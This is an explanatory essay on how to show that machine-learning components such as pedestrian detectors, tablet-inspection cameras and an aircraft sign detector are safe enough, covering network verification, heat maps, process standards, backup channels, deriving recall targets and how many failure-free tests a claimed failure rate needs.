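Developers can trace requirements to the data instead. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) does this for a component that recognises pedestrians for an emergency brake, using a matrix that links each safety requirement to requirements on the training and test data. One data requirement is that every image must show the scene from a camera position representative of the one on the car. Another limits non-pedestrian objects to types that may appear where the car is meant to drive. An assessor can check such requirements one by one, and a gap in the matrix would reveal a hazard for which nobody had collected data.

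The matrix cannot establish whether the network learned what the data were meant to teach. A thousand correctly labelled pictures of pedestrians at dusk are evidence of careful preparation, but a model trained on them may still miss pedestrians at dusk. Conventional checks remain useful for finding faults such as divisions by zero in the surrounding software, but these faults have little to do with whether the component can recognise a pedestrian.

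### What proofs about networks cover

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) points out that a test checks one input, while a proof can cover every input in a region. Local robustness is the property that researchers study most. They take a photograph that the model labels correctly, allow every pixel to change by up to a small amount, and try to prove that the label stays the same for all the resulting photographs. A verification tool finds a proof, finds a counterexample (an altered photograph with a different label), or stops without an answer.

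The tools calculate limits on what each layer of the network can output. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, so both results lie between −2 and 2. The next layer computes z = y₁ + y₂. A tool that keeps only the ranges of y₁ and y₂ will calculate that z lies between −4 and 4. But z equals 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. If safety required z to stay below 3, the network would meet the requirement, but the tool would fail to prove it.

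Better tools track how each layer depends on the original inputs, so they find the exact range here. They still have to approximate neurons that might be active or inactive. If the resulting bounds are too loose, the tool splits the problem into two cases, one with a neuron active and one with it inactive. Each split can double the work, and 30 undecided neurons give over a billion cases. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states that for some families of networks, any method that always reaches an answer needs time that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Memory is another limit. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the weights of one very wide layer take up about 4 gigabytes.

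Verification tools compete annually. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results on five sets of problems.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proofs | Counter-examples | Unsettled |
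|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turn advice obeys stated rules | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Indoor object recognition | 0.5–7.4 million | Same label after a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after limited changes to the pixels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
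| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after changes of 1 brightness level in 255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. Transformers, the design behind language models, combine their inputs in ways that are harder to bound. The winner left more than a third of the transformer problems unsettled, although those networks were less than a thousandth the size of the large image classifier. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but it gave ten wrong answers on other sets, and this set would rarely expose a false proof because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed it, had removed most cases with counterexamples. Because of this selection, the proportions in the table also do not estimate how often networks are stable in general.

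The previous year's results were similar. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the same tool won by settling 2,575 problems from a smaller collection, whose largest network also had 138 million parameters. Outside the competition, *Veriphi* (2026) applied verification to a 106-million-parameter model that schedules the transport of equipment for Airbus. It proved that the model's answers were stable under changes of up to 5% for four of ten sampled problems. The Qwen language model that gave 80 different texts about Richard Feynman has 235 billion parameters, about 1,700 times as many as the largest network in either competition.

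Many of the proved properties are also very narrow. The camera movements in the indoor set are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The proofs also depend on software that may have bugs. Five of the tools in 2026 gave ten or more wrong answers, though the runner-up gave none. Because of rounding, some counterexamples the organisers found in 2025 changed the output on one type of hardware but not on another.

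A proof of local robustness does not establish that the label was right. If the model mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post, a tool may prove that it will keep doing so when the picture changes slightly. A person has to supply the correct label, so such proofs are usually summarised as a measurement on test cases. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that sorts small photographs into ten kinds of object. It labelled 83.5% of 10,000 test photographs correctly. For 66.0%, the verification tool could also prove that no change of up to 2 brightness levels per pixel would alter the correct label. Like the 83.5%, the 66.0% is a performance indicator that depends on representative test photographs.

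Proofs achieve more when a network's inputs are a few physical quantities. The collision-avoidance networks receive five numbers describing the state of the aircraft, so engineers can write rules about the advice the networks should give. The tool settled all 186 problems based on these rules. It also settled all 12 problems in another set, where the task was to prove safety conditions for controllers over their entire range of states.

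Some researchers have tried to extend this success to images by connecting an image generator to the network. In one set of competition problems, the generator takes a distance and four other numbers and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. The tool then tries to prove that the network's estimate of the distance is about right. This is much closer to a statement about vehicles than a limit on pixel changes is. The winner found 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples among 21 problems, on networks with up to 68 million parameters. But each proof covers only the pictures that the generator can produce from a small range of numbers. Engineers would still have to compare those pictures with real ones to know whether the proof applies on a road.

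### Heat maps and other explanations

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output, which can reveal that the model relies on the wrong feature. If the map for a rejected tablet highlights a scratch on the conveyor belt, the camera may be rejecting tablets because of the belt. For this kind of reason, the draft Annex 22 calls for manufacturers to review the features behind a model's decisions.

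A sensible heat map is weak evidence that an output is right. Suppose the camera accepts a cracked tablet, and the map shows that the crack influenced the decision more than anything else. The map highlights the right feature, but the decision is wrong. To discover the mistake, the engineer has to know that the tablet is cracked, and an engineer who knows that doesn't need the map.

Some saliency maps do not depend much on what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested several methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network's reasoning should change drastically. Maps from some methods did change, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM still produced much the same picture after the higher layers had become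 random. The paper compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. A person looking at the outline of a tablet could easily take it as evidence that the network had examined the tablet.

Newer methods try to identify the calculations inside a network that produce a given behaviour. If they succeeded, an engineer might read a network somewhat as an assessor reads code, and the argument by elimination would lose one of its steps. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that certain findings of this type hold throughout a small region around an input, and not just for the input itself. It also shows that such proofs can guide the removal of unneeded parts, but it does so on a model with 1,218 parameters and leaves open whether the advantage carries over to real models. For components of practical size, explanations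 are for now a way to find faults and choose further tests.

### Sampling behaviour on test cases

Testing the component on new cases requires people who can recognise a pedestrian, but not a specification of one. It works for a network of any size or design, and it directly estimates how often the component is wrong. Even some verification tools now use this approach. For example, NNV, which came fifth in the 2026 competition, includes a method that handles large networks better but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

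Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute for safe AI, warns against trusting a measured performance figure on its own. In its *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, a network recognises 470 of 480 road-construction signs, a sensitivity of 98%. Allowing for the limited number of signs gives a cautious estimate of 96%, and accounting for how well calibrated the model's confidence scores are lowers this to about 95%. The institute recommends further adjustments for weaknesses in the data and in the description of the environment.

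The last reduction is debatable, since the network missed ten signs regardless of its confidence scores. The general warning is still sound, because a sensitivity of 98% is worth little if the test contained no signs in rain. But the remedy is mostly more measurement, such as larger samples, better coverage of conditions and checks on the labels. It doesn't bring back a kind of evidence the argument had eliminated.

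The measurement can also include other evidence. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, accept that proof about the worst case is neither necessary nor realistic for most applications, because all of them tolerate some risk. They estimate the share of inputs in each small region that the model gets wrong, weight it by how often such inputs occur in use, and add up the results. The total is the failure probability from Pai's formula, and it includes evidence about the model's stability.

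### The argument for static models

The argument for relying on measurement applies even to a static model, such as the one in the tablet camera. Freezing the weights does not supply a specification of a cracked coating, make the weights traceable, or make the heat maps more reliable. Nearly all the networks in the verification competitions are static too. Dong and colleagues say that machine learning increases "apparent non-determinism" and therefore requires probabilistic claims, but the argument for measurement does not depend on learned components behaving randomly.

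Conversely, suppose a short program picks 50 tablets at random from each batch of 10,000 to send to the laboratory. Its output differs every time, but the requirement that every set of 50 be equally likely specifies its task completely. An assessor can read the code and trace each line to that requirement, and a few test runs would probably satisfy most people. Varying output is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the problem, which arises when a component's behaviour comes from examples, for a task that nobody can fully specify.

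### Process standards for machine learning

Aviation accepts conventional software largely on evidence of disciplined development, without a failure rate. Regulators and standards bodies are now extending this approach to learned components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its version learning assurance, and set it out in a concept paper whose second issue appeared in 2024. It covers requirements, data management, training, checks on the trained model, and putting the model onto the aircraft's hardware. In November 2025 the agency published proposed guidance on trustworthy AI for consultation. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have been preparing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324. Pai noted in 2025 that the industry was still drafting its guidelines.

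The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. It supplements ISO 26262 with guidance on safety requirements for AI, data, and monitoring after release. For safety systems more generally, the IET concludes that developers cannot currently show that AI complies with conventional good practice, and need other safety arguments. It offers ten "pillars of assurance" for these arguments, but warns that there is no consensus yet.

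The best reason to give process some of the weight is that it can catch errors that a test cannot. Suppose a technician wrongly believes that hairline cracks in the coating are harmless and labels all such tablets "good" in both the training and test data. The camera learns to accept them and scores 99%. Testing more tablets labelled by the same technician would only make the wrong result more precise. Requiring a second person to label a sample independently could expose the mistake. Records of where each photograph came from can also reveal that test photographs have leaked into the training set. A measured miss rate deserves little trust without such controls.

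But process evidence cannot replace the miss rate. Two teams could follow the same standard with equal care and produce cameras that miss 2% and 8% of defects, because one team had harder defects to detect or chose a less suitable network. In conventional software, reviewers can find a mistake by comparing the code with the requirements, so a disciplined process affects the product fairly directly. With a network, they can review the data and the training procedure, but they can learn almost nothing from inspecting the trained weights.

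Process standards also depend on measured performance. EASA's definition of learning assurance includes meeting the requirements at a specified level of performance, and Pai cites regulatory proposals to connect numerical safety targets with a model's performance metrics. AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety arguments about machine learning, has a stage for performance and robustness requirements. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) proposes merging the two, so that every performance requirement states the conditions under which it must hold, such as the amount of noise in the camera image. All of these approaches still require measuring the component's error rates under the stated conditions. Measuring the labellers' error rate would also help, since the test results depend on it.

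### Backup channels and run-time checks

The other way to rely less on measurement is to make safety depend less on the component. A drug pump might use a learned controller to adjust the dose and a short conventional program to cap delivery at 5 millilitres an hour. Engineers can specify, trace and prove the limit. If only doses above it are life-threatening, the makers need far less evidence about the learned controller. They still have to measure how often it chooses a wrong dose below the limit, including doses that are too low.

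Perception is harder to protect, because a simple check can rarely determine the right answer. A scale beside the conveyor belt would catch a broken tablet but not one with a hairline crack. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) argues that in settings such as city streets, only deep networks can find pedestrians in camera images. A car with radar can detect that something is in the road without classifying it, so a backup doesn't have to repeat the whole task. But a car that braked hard for every drifting plastic bag would also be dangerous, and telling a bag from a child again requires the kind of perception that is hard to check.

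Engineers can also monitor the component for signs that it is about to fail. A low confidence score is the obvious sign, but the same survey warns against using a neural network's raw scores, because a network can be wrong with high confidence. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) instead runs the perception component on data, records where it performs badly, and trains a monitor to recognise those conditions using rules that people can read. These rules make the monitor easier to review than a neural network, but the monitor is also learned, so its makers need to measure how many failures it misses and how often it raises a false alarm.

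Another option is to add a second detector. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* suggests running several pedestrian detectors with different models and training sets, and treating disagreement as a warning. Suppose each of two detectors misses 1% of pedestrians. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian in 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, or 1 in 10,000. But suppose all the misses happen in fog, which accounts for 2% of encounters, and each detector misses half of the pedestrians there. Each still misses 1% overall. Even if their misses within the fog are independent, both fail together in 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 of encounters, or 1 in 200, which is 50 times as often. There is no warning in these cases because the detectors agree.

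Separate tests of the two detectors would give a 1% miss rate for each but wouldn't show how often both miss in the same encounter. The developers have to run both on the same encounters and count the joint misses. They also have to count false alarms, because those from the two detectors add up. If each detector causes needless braking once in 1,000 kilometres, a car that brakes when either one is triggered will brake needlessly about once in 500.

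Sometimes the backup is a person. Pai analyses a system that uses a camera to warn pilots when their aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign at an airport. Pilots look out for these signs anyway, so losing the warning counts as a minor failure. The limit for minor failures is one per thousand flight hours, a million times looser than the limit of one per billion for catastrophic failures. Applying the looser limit assumes that crews stay as watchful with the system as without it. If pilots come to rely on the warning, they may start to miss signs in the same conditions as the camera, so an operator who wants to use the looser limit should measure how often crews miss signs with the system switched on.

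## From a limit on harm to a metric and a target value

A factory that chose by accuracy would prefer a camera that accepts every tablet, which is 99% accurate, to the tablet camera, which is 97.97% accurate. An indicator can serve as evidence of safety only if it measures the errors that lead to a particular harm and someone has worked out how many of those errors are tolerable.

### Which errors to count

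Suppose the factory considers one defective tablet in a patient's hands as bad as c good tablets in the bin. The useful camera's errors are then as bad as wasting 5c + 198 good tablets, while accepting everything is as bad as wasting 100c. The useful camera is better if c is above 198/95, or about 2.1. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, which sets c at 1, far too low for medicines. The right value of c also depends on the defect's severity. It might be worth wasting a few good tablets to catch one with a faint scratch, and thousands to catch one containing the wrong drug. The factory therefore needs a separate miss rate for each kind of defect, with the strictest limits on the most harmful ones.

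The harm from a given miss rate depends on the base rate, the share of tablets that are defective before inspection. With 1% defective and a miss rate of 5%, 5 in every 10,000 tablets on the belt are defective and get past the camera. If the factory tolerates only 1 in 10,000, the miss rate must not exceed 0.0001/0.01, or 1%, so the camera fails the requirement. If a better press cuts the base rate to 0.1%, the tolerable miss rate rises to 10% and the same camera passes. Its precision falls from 32% to 4.5%, even though patients are safer, because it now rejects far fewer defective tablets but about as many good ones.

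A false alarm wastes medicine in the tablet factory, but it can injure someone in a car. ISO 21448 is the standard for hazards that arise when nothing in a road vehicle has broken but its functions are not good enough for the situation. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that the standard's example for automatic emergency brakes concerns unintended braking, which can cause the car behind to crash into the braking car. Such a brake needs limits on both false alarms and missed obstacles, because a brake that never operates would meet a limit on false alarms alone.

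Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, describe a less obvious version of this problem. Their component finds cars in laser-scanner data, and its target limits the share of wrong detections among those it passes on to the software that steers the car. It can meet the target by discarding uncertain detections. But if it discards every detection in a scan, that scan counts as having no wrong detections, so it could also meet the target by discarding nearly everything. Some of the settings that met the target discarded most of the correct detections. Patel and Jung therefore also report the share of correct detections kept for every setting that meets the target.

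Even a miss rate can include many misses that pose little danger. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers the usual score as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. For each error that three detection systems made on recorded drives, they calculated how hard the car would have had to brake or steer as a result. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error.

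Counting consequences can also reverse a ranking. On one set of drives, the system CenterPoint reported 40,172 cars that did not exist, and AB3DMOT reported 36,239. But AB3DMOT's phantom cars lasted longer and would have caused about 50% more needless braking in total. Kaul and colleagues recommend their measures for finding errors worth studying, not for certification. Their check for possible collisions ignores lanes, and about 90% of the missed cars it graded as critical on those drives were outside the car's path. In a simpler example, *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) compares two estimates of a truck's position that get the same score on standard measures, though one places the truck farther away than it really is.

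The choice of metric should therefore start from the hazard. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) requires the safety assessment to identify the concrete failures in a component's output that contribute to hazards. It suggests taking limits on risk from existing systems, standards, or the views of experts and users. In the Fraunhofer IKS example of road-construction signs, the hazard is a missed sign, so the institute measures recall (also called sensitivity). The remaining task is to work out how high recall must be.

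### A recall target for an aircraft's sign detector

Pai derives such a number for the system that warns pilots of "no entry" signs at airports. A neural network checks each camera image for a sign, and a short conventional program confirms the sign only if the network has detected it often enough.

The derivation starts from the limit for minor failures, one per thousand flight hours. Over an average flight of four hours, this limit would allow 40 failures in 10,000 flights. But the warning can fail for several reasons, and the fault tree allows missed signs to cause only 4 failures in 10,000 flights. Pai assumes that an aircraft passes two signs per flight and therefore halves this figure. The component may then miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations, where a taxi operation is in effect one trip along the ground past one sign.

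The network has several chances to detect each sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and the system must be able to detect a sign from 85 metres away. At 30 knots, the aircraft travels 46 metres if the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and it needs another 20 metres to stop when braking at 6 metres per second squared. This leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to confirm the sign. The component uses 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6, so it fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more.

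Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in any one image. If the 12 results are independent, the number of misses follows the same binomial formula as the camera's misses among 100 defective tablets. Adding up the probabilities of 7, 8 and so on up to 12 misses gives

failure probability = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

For p = 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 0.0000468. The other five terms add 0.0000034, for a total of about 0.5 in 10,000. The total rises with p and reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the target at 0.1 to leave a margin, so the network must find the sign in at least 90% of the test images that contain one. This recall of 0.9 becomes an acceptance criterion, which is a value that the indicator must reach and that is fixed before the test.

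This target depends heavily on the confirmation rule. The same formula allows a miss rate of about 0.173 per image if 5 detections are enough, but only 0.083 if the program requires 7. A lower threshold also causes more false alarms. If the network detected a non-existent sign in 10% of images, independently each time, the component would wrongly confirm a sign in about 5 of every 10,000 sequences of 12 images with a threshold of 6, and in about 43 with a threshold of 5. Pai leaves false detections for later work and acknowledges that this makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

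The choice of formula also affects the result. An earlier assessment of the same system used the Poisson distribution and arrived at a threshold of 5 and a maximum miss rate of 0.19. Under the binomial formula, a system with those values would miss about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

### The number of test images

The true miss rate could be higher than the measured one, so the test needs enough images to keep the difference small. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to the average of n independent measurements between 0 and 1. Here each measurement is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. For any tolerance ε,

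Pr(measured and true rates differ by more than ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

If the right-hand side is to be no larger than an accepted error probability δ, then solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai chooses δ = 0.001 and sets the tolerance at half the gap between the tolerable rate and the target, so ε = 0.5 × (0.124 − 0.1) = 0.012. Dividing the numerator, 7.601, by the denominator, 0.000288, and rounding up gives 26,393 samples. A network whose true miss rate is above 0.112 has at most a 0.001 chance of a measured miss rate of 0.1 or less. At 0.112, the binomial formula gives about 1 missed sign in 10,000, which is half the limit.

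The number is this large partly because the inequality holds for any distribution, including the one with the greatest possible variance, 0.25. Misses that occur 10% of the time have a variance of only 0.09. The normal approximation, which Pai mentions as an alternative, uses this smaller variance and needs about 6,800 samples. With either method, halving the tolerance quadruples the number of samples.

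Every sample must be an image that contains a sign, and the samples must be independent. Twelve images from the same approach to a sign are not 12 independent samples. If each approach contributes only one sample, the test needs 26,393 approaches, or about 13,200 flights at two signs per flight.

### When the images fail together

The binomial formula also treats the 12 images in each sequence as independent, and Pai says they are not. The aircraft moves only 19 metres while the camera takes them. Snow that covers half the sign in the first image will still cover half of it in the twelfth, and a static network tends to make the same mistake on nearly identical images.

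If the image results are instead fully dependent, all 12 images succeed or fail together. The extra images then don't help, and the failure probability is p. With p = 0.1, the component misses 1,000 signs in 10,000, which is 500 times the limit, yet it still meets the acceptance criterion because its recall is 0.9.

Engineers can model the cases in between with a beta-binomial distribution, which Betschinske and colleagues mention as a way to allow for dependence between the errors of several sensors. For the aircraft, the model draws each approach's miss rate at random from a distribution with an average of 0.1. The more these rates vary between approaches, the stronger the correlation between images from the same approach. The table shows the result for four correlations, all with a recall of 0.9.

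| Correlation between images | Missed signs per 10,000 | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 81 | 41 |
| 1 (all the same) | 1,000 | 500 |

A correlation of 0.01 uses up nearly all of the margin between 0.1 and 0.124. Real correlations are probably much higher. In one recording that Kaul and colleagues examined, a detector failed for about 16 seconds, or some 160 frames, to locate a car almost straight ahead. Even if each frame had a 90% chance of a miss, the probability of 160 independent misses in a row would be about 1 in 20 million.

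### Pai's defence of the independence assumption

Pai replies that the assumption serves only to set the requirements. Engineers must verify the finished component on real sequences of images, with whatever dependence exists between the images. Pai also argues that the requirements meet the safety limit "by construction", because they follow mathematically from it.

The argument from construction does not justify the recall target, because the target follows from the limit only if the misses are independent. The all-or-nothing component meets the target while missing 500 times as many signs as the limit allows. The point about verification is much stronger. One of Pai's requirements is that the whole component fail to confirm a sign in fewer than 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. Engineers who test this on complete approaches don't have to assume anything about how the images within an approach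 are related. The network's developers then use the recall target as a guide, and the evidence of safety comes from the tests on complete approaches.

Recall per image cannot be sufficient evidence, however many images the test contains. Suppose the network never recognises a sign half covered in snow, and such signs make up 1 in 5,000 approaches. Missing them uses up the entire limit of 2 in 10,000 but lowers the recall by at most 0.0002, far less than the test's tolerance of 0.012. High recall isn't strictly necessary either. A network that missed every second image would have a recall of 0.5, but the component would still confirm every sign, with detections in 6 of its 12 images.

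Testing complete approaches with the same error probability of 0.001 would take about 34,500 independent approaches without a single missed sign. Hoeffding's inequality requires nearly as many approaches if each supplies one independent image. The normal approximation reduces the number of images to about 6,800, but a test on individual images establishes only the recall. Deriving the share of missed signs from the recall still requires assuming that the 12 images are independent.

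A smaller test can at least show whether that assumption is badly wrong. With a miss rate of 0.1 and independent images, about 1 approach in 230 should contain 5 or more misses, or about 2 in a test of 500 approaches. With a correlation of 0.1, about 1 in 24 would, or about 21 in 500. Engineers could then look at what the approaches with many misses had in common, such as snow or low sun, and either improve the network or restrict its intended use.

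### A road-vehicle method that assumes the worst

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, derive a target without assuming that successive images are independent. According to Betschinske and colleagues, an annex of ISO 21448 has adopted their method. In their simplified example, a car drives along a straight road at constant speed and must stop for stationary objects. The safety limit is fewer than 1 collision per 100,000 kilometres, and

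collisions per km = objects per km × probability of failing to brake for an object

If statistics show that the car encounters fewer than 1 object per 100 kilometres, it can fail to brake for at most 1 object in 1,000 and stay within the limit of 1 collision per 100,000 kilometres (0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 per kilometre). Both rates are uncertain estimates. If the upper limit for each has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, the limit on collisions holds with at least 95% confidence.

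The car takes several images of each object as it approaches, and one detection in time is enough to make it brake. If errors were independent across images, three images with a miss rate of 10% each would meet the target, since 0.1³ is 0.001. Vaicenavicius and colleagues do not rely on this repetition and apply the target of 0.001 to a single image. This remains valid however strongly the errors are correlated, because the probability of missing the object in every image can never exceed the probability of missing it in the best one.

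A similar worst-case calculation works for the aircraft. The network misses 12p images per approach on average. An approach fails only if it contains at least 7 misses, so at most 12p/7 of approaches can fail. To keep this below 2 in 10,000, p must be below about 1 in 8,600, which means a recall of about 0.9999 instead of 0.9. This target is safe under any dependence between the images, but it is stricter than necessary if the detector's errors vary from one image to the next. The developers would do better to measure failures per approach than to assume either independence or the worst case.

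Both derivations start with a limit on an event such as a missed sign or a collision. ISO 21448 also gives a formula for working back from an injury to the behaviour that may cause it. For false emergency braking, it amounts to

tolerable rate of false braking = limit on injuries / (E × C × S)

where E is the probability that another car is close enough behind to be in danger, C the probability that its driver then cannot avoid a collision, and S the probability that the collision causes an injury. Suppose the limit is 1 injury per 100 million kilometres, and E, C and S are 1/5, 1/10 and 1/4. Their product is 1/200, so the car may brake falsely once in 500,000 kilometres. The standard uses the term "acceptance criterion" for the limit on harm itself, and Patel and Jung call the number derived for a detector a performance target.

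In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), Putze, Westhofen and colleagues object that the formula covers only one kind of hazardous behaviour. Swerving or braking too late may cause the same injury, so the limit has to cover all of these behaviours together. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that developers treat the limit as a budget and divide it among the ways a system can fail, weighted by how often the car encounters the conditions for each. Putze and colleagues also point out that E, C and S can depend on the automated car. If its route planner prefers busy motorways, another car may be close behind 2 times in 5 instead of 1 in 5, and the tolerable rate of false braking falls to once in a million kilometres. Figures from human drivers therefore can't simply replace measurements of these factors.

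The calculation can also go the other way, from a measured miss rate to a probability of crashing. *The missing link* does this for a car approaching a stopped vehicle, where the car crashes only if the detector misses the vehicle in at least 14 of up to 55 frames. Like Pai, it uses the binomial formula, and it acknowledges that the misses would not be independent for an unusual-looking vehicle. The detector missed 4.5% of vehicles ahead in crowded scenes and 5.2% elsewhere. But the test data contained only 67 frames of crowded scenes, compared with 1,479 of other scenes, so the upper confidence limits were 11.0% and 6.7%. With these limits, the calculated probability of 14 or more misses was about 180 times as high in crowded scenes as elsewhere. Crowded scenes made up only about 4% of all scenes but nearly 90% of the estimated risk, mostly because so few frames of them were tested.

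## How many tests a claimed failure rate needs

Testing the vehicle detector on more frames of crowded scenes would have brought the upper confidence limit on its miss rate closer to the measured rate. Even when a test finds no misses, the upper limit is still above zero, though a larger test gives a lower limit.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the tablet factory wants to claim that its camera misses fewer than 1 in 100 defective tablets. It shows the camera n new defective tablets, and the camera rejects them all. If the true miss rate were p and the tablets were independent draws, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The factory can make its claim if a camera exactly at the limit would have been unlikely to pass, so this chance must be no larger than an accepted error probability δ:

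(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ, and therefore n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the factory needs 299 defective tablets. Since only 1% of its tablets are defective, it has to search through about 30,000 to find them. The 34,500 taxi approaches for the airport sign detector came from the same formula with δ = 0.001.

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), supporting a claimed failure rate of p takes about 3/p tests without a failure when p is small. A system that fails with probability p would fail three times on average in that many tests, and its chance of not failing at all is about 5%.

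If failures occur, the factory has to add up the binomial probabilities of that many failures or fewer, and it needs more tests.

| Failures in the test | Tests to claim 1 in 100 (95% confidence) | Tests to claim 1 in 1,000 (95%) | Tests to claim 1 in 1,000 (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | 6,636 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 | 8,403 |

A system has to be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure probability is 1 in 2,000, it will get through 2,995 tests without a failure only 22% of the time. At 1 in 10,000, it will pass 74% of the time. A plan that allows two failures in 6,294 tests gives the same protection against systems that don't meet the claim, and passes the 1 in 10,000 system 97% of the time. The developers have to choose the plan before testing starts, because otherwise they could keep adding tests until the system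 passed.

A component can also pass by being overcautious. *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies the bound to software that estimates shoppers' ages from photographs and must refer under-age customers to a member of staff. The paper sets the age threshold after the test, just above the highest estimate for any under-age face, so the software always passes, but this causes false alarms. In a simulation with 600 under-age faces, a single unusually high estimate pushed the threshold to 26.9 years, and 29% of adults would have needed a manual check.

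The bound still holds if the developers choose a single threshold after the test. The true miss rate exceeds p only if all n estimates fall below the level that a share p of under-age customers would exceed, and the chance of that is again (1 − p)ⁿ. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues warn that choosing the threshold after the test could make the result optimistic, and this warning does apply if the developers also use the same faces to choose between several models.

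### Retesting after a repair

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a test of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The utility company volunteered to show that the software failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, where a demand is a sequence of sensor readings that calls for a shutdown. This limit was modest because the reactor had other protection, including a simple backup without software. The company had a simulator that both sides accepted as representative, and the plan was to run 5,000 demands without a failure.

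If the software failed, its developers would have to find and repair the fault. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test, which ignores both the earlier successes and the failure. Littlewood and Wright instead count both, as if the repair had made no difference. Their Bayesian calculation requires 4,602 demands without a failure, or 6,635 in total with one. If the software fails on the first demand, it must therefore handle another 6,634 without failing, compared with 4,602 under the proposal. If it fails on the 1,000th, it must handle another 5,635. Repeating the original test is stricter only if the failure comes after the 2,033rd demand.

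This method assumes that the repair does no harm. That may be reasonable when a programmer corrects one line of code, but repairing a neural network usually means retraining it, which can change its output for any input. A retrained tablet camera might miss defects that the old one caught, so the old one's successes are weak evidence that the new one is reliable. The factory can reuse the old test photographs only if it did not use them to train or choose the new model.

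### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation allows roughly one catastrophic failure of a given kind per billion flight hours. By the zero-failure bound, showing this at 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 340 years.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method avoids this problem. Their main example is ten times stricter, with a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. The average wait for the first failure would be 1.14 million years when testing one copy of the system and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

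Reliability-growth models predict the reliability of a program from how quickly it has improved as developers removed bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. A model fitted to these results predicts that each further repair will divide the failure probability by about four, and that the program will reach the required level after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only once in about 107 trillion inputs, so at ten inputs per second the developers would wait 340,000 years to find it. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.) For the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. All these figures also assume that a trend seen over six repairs continues far beyond them.

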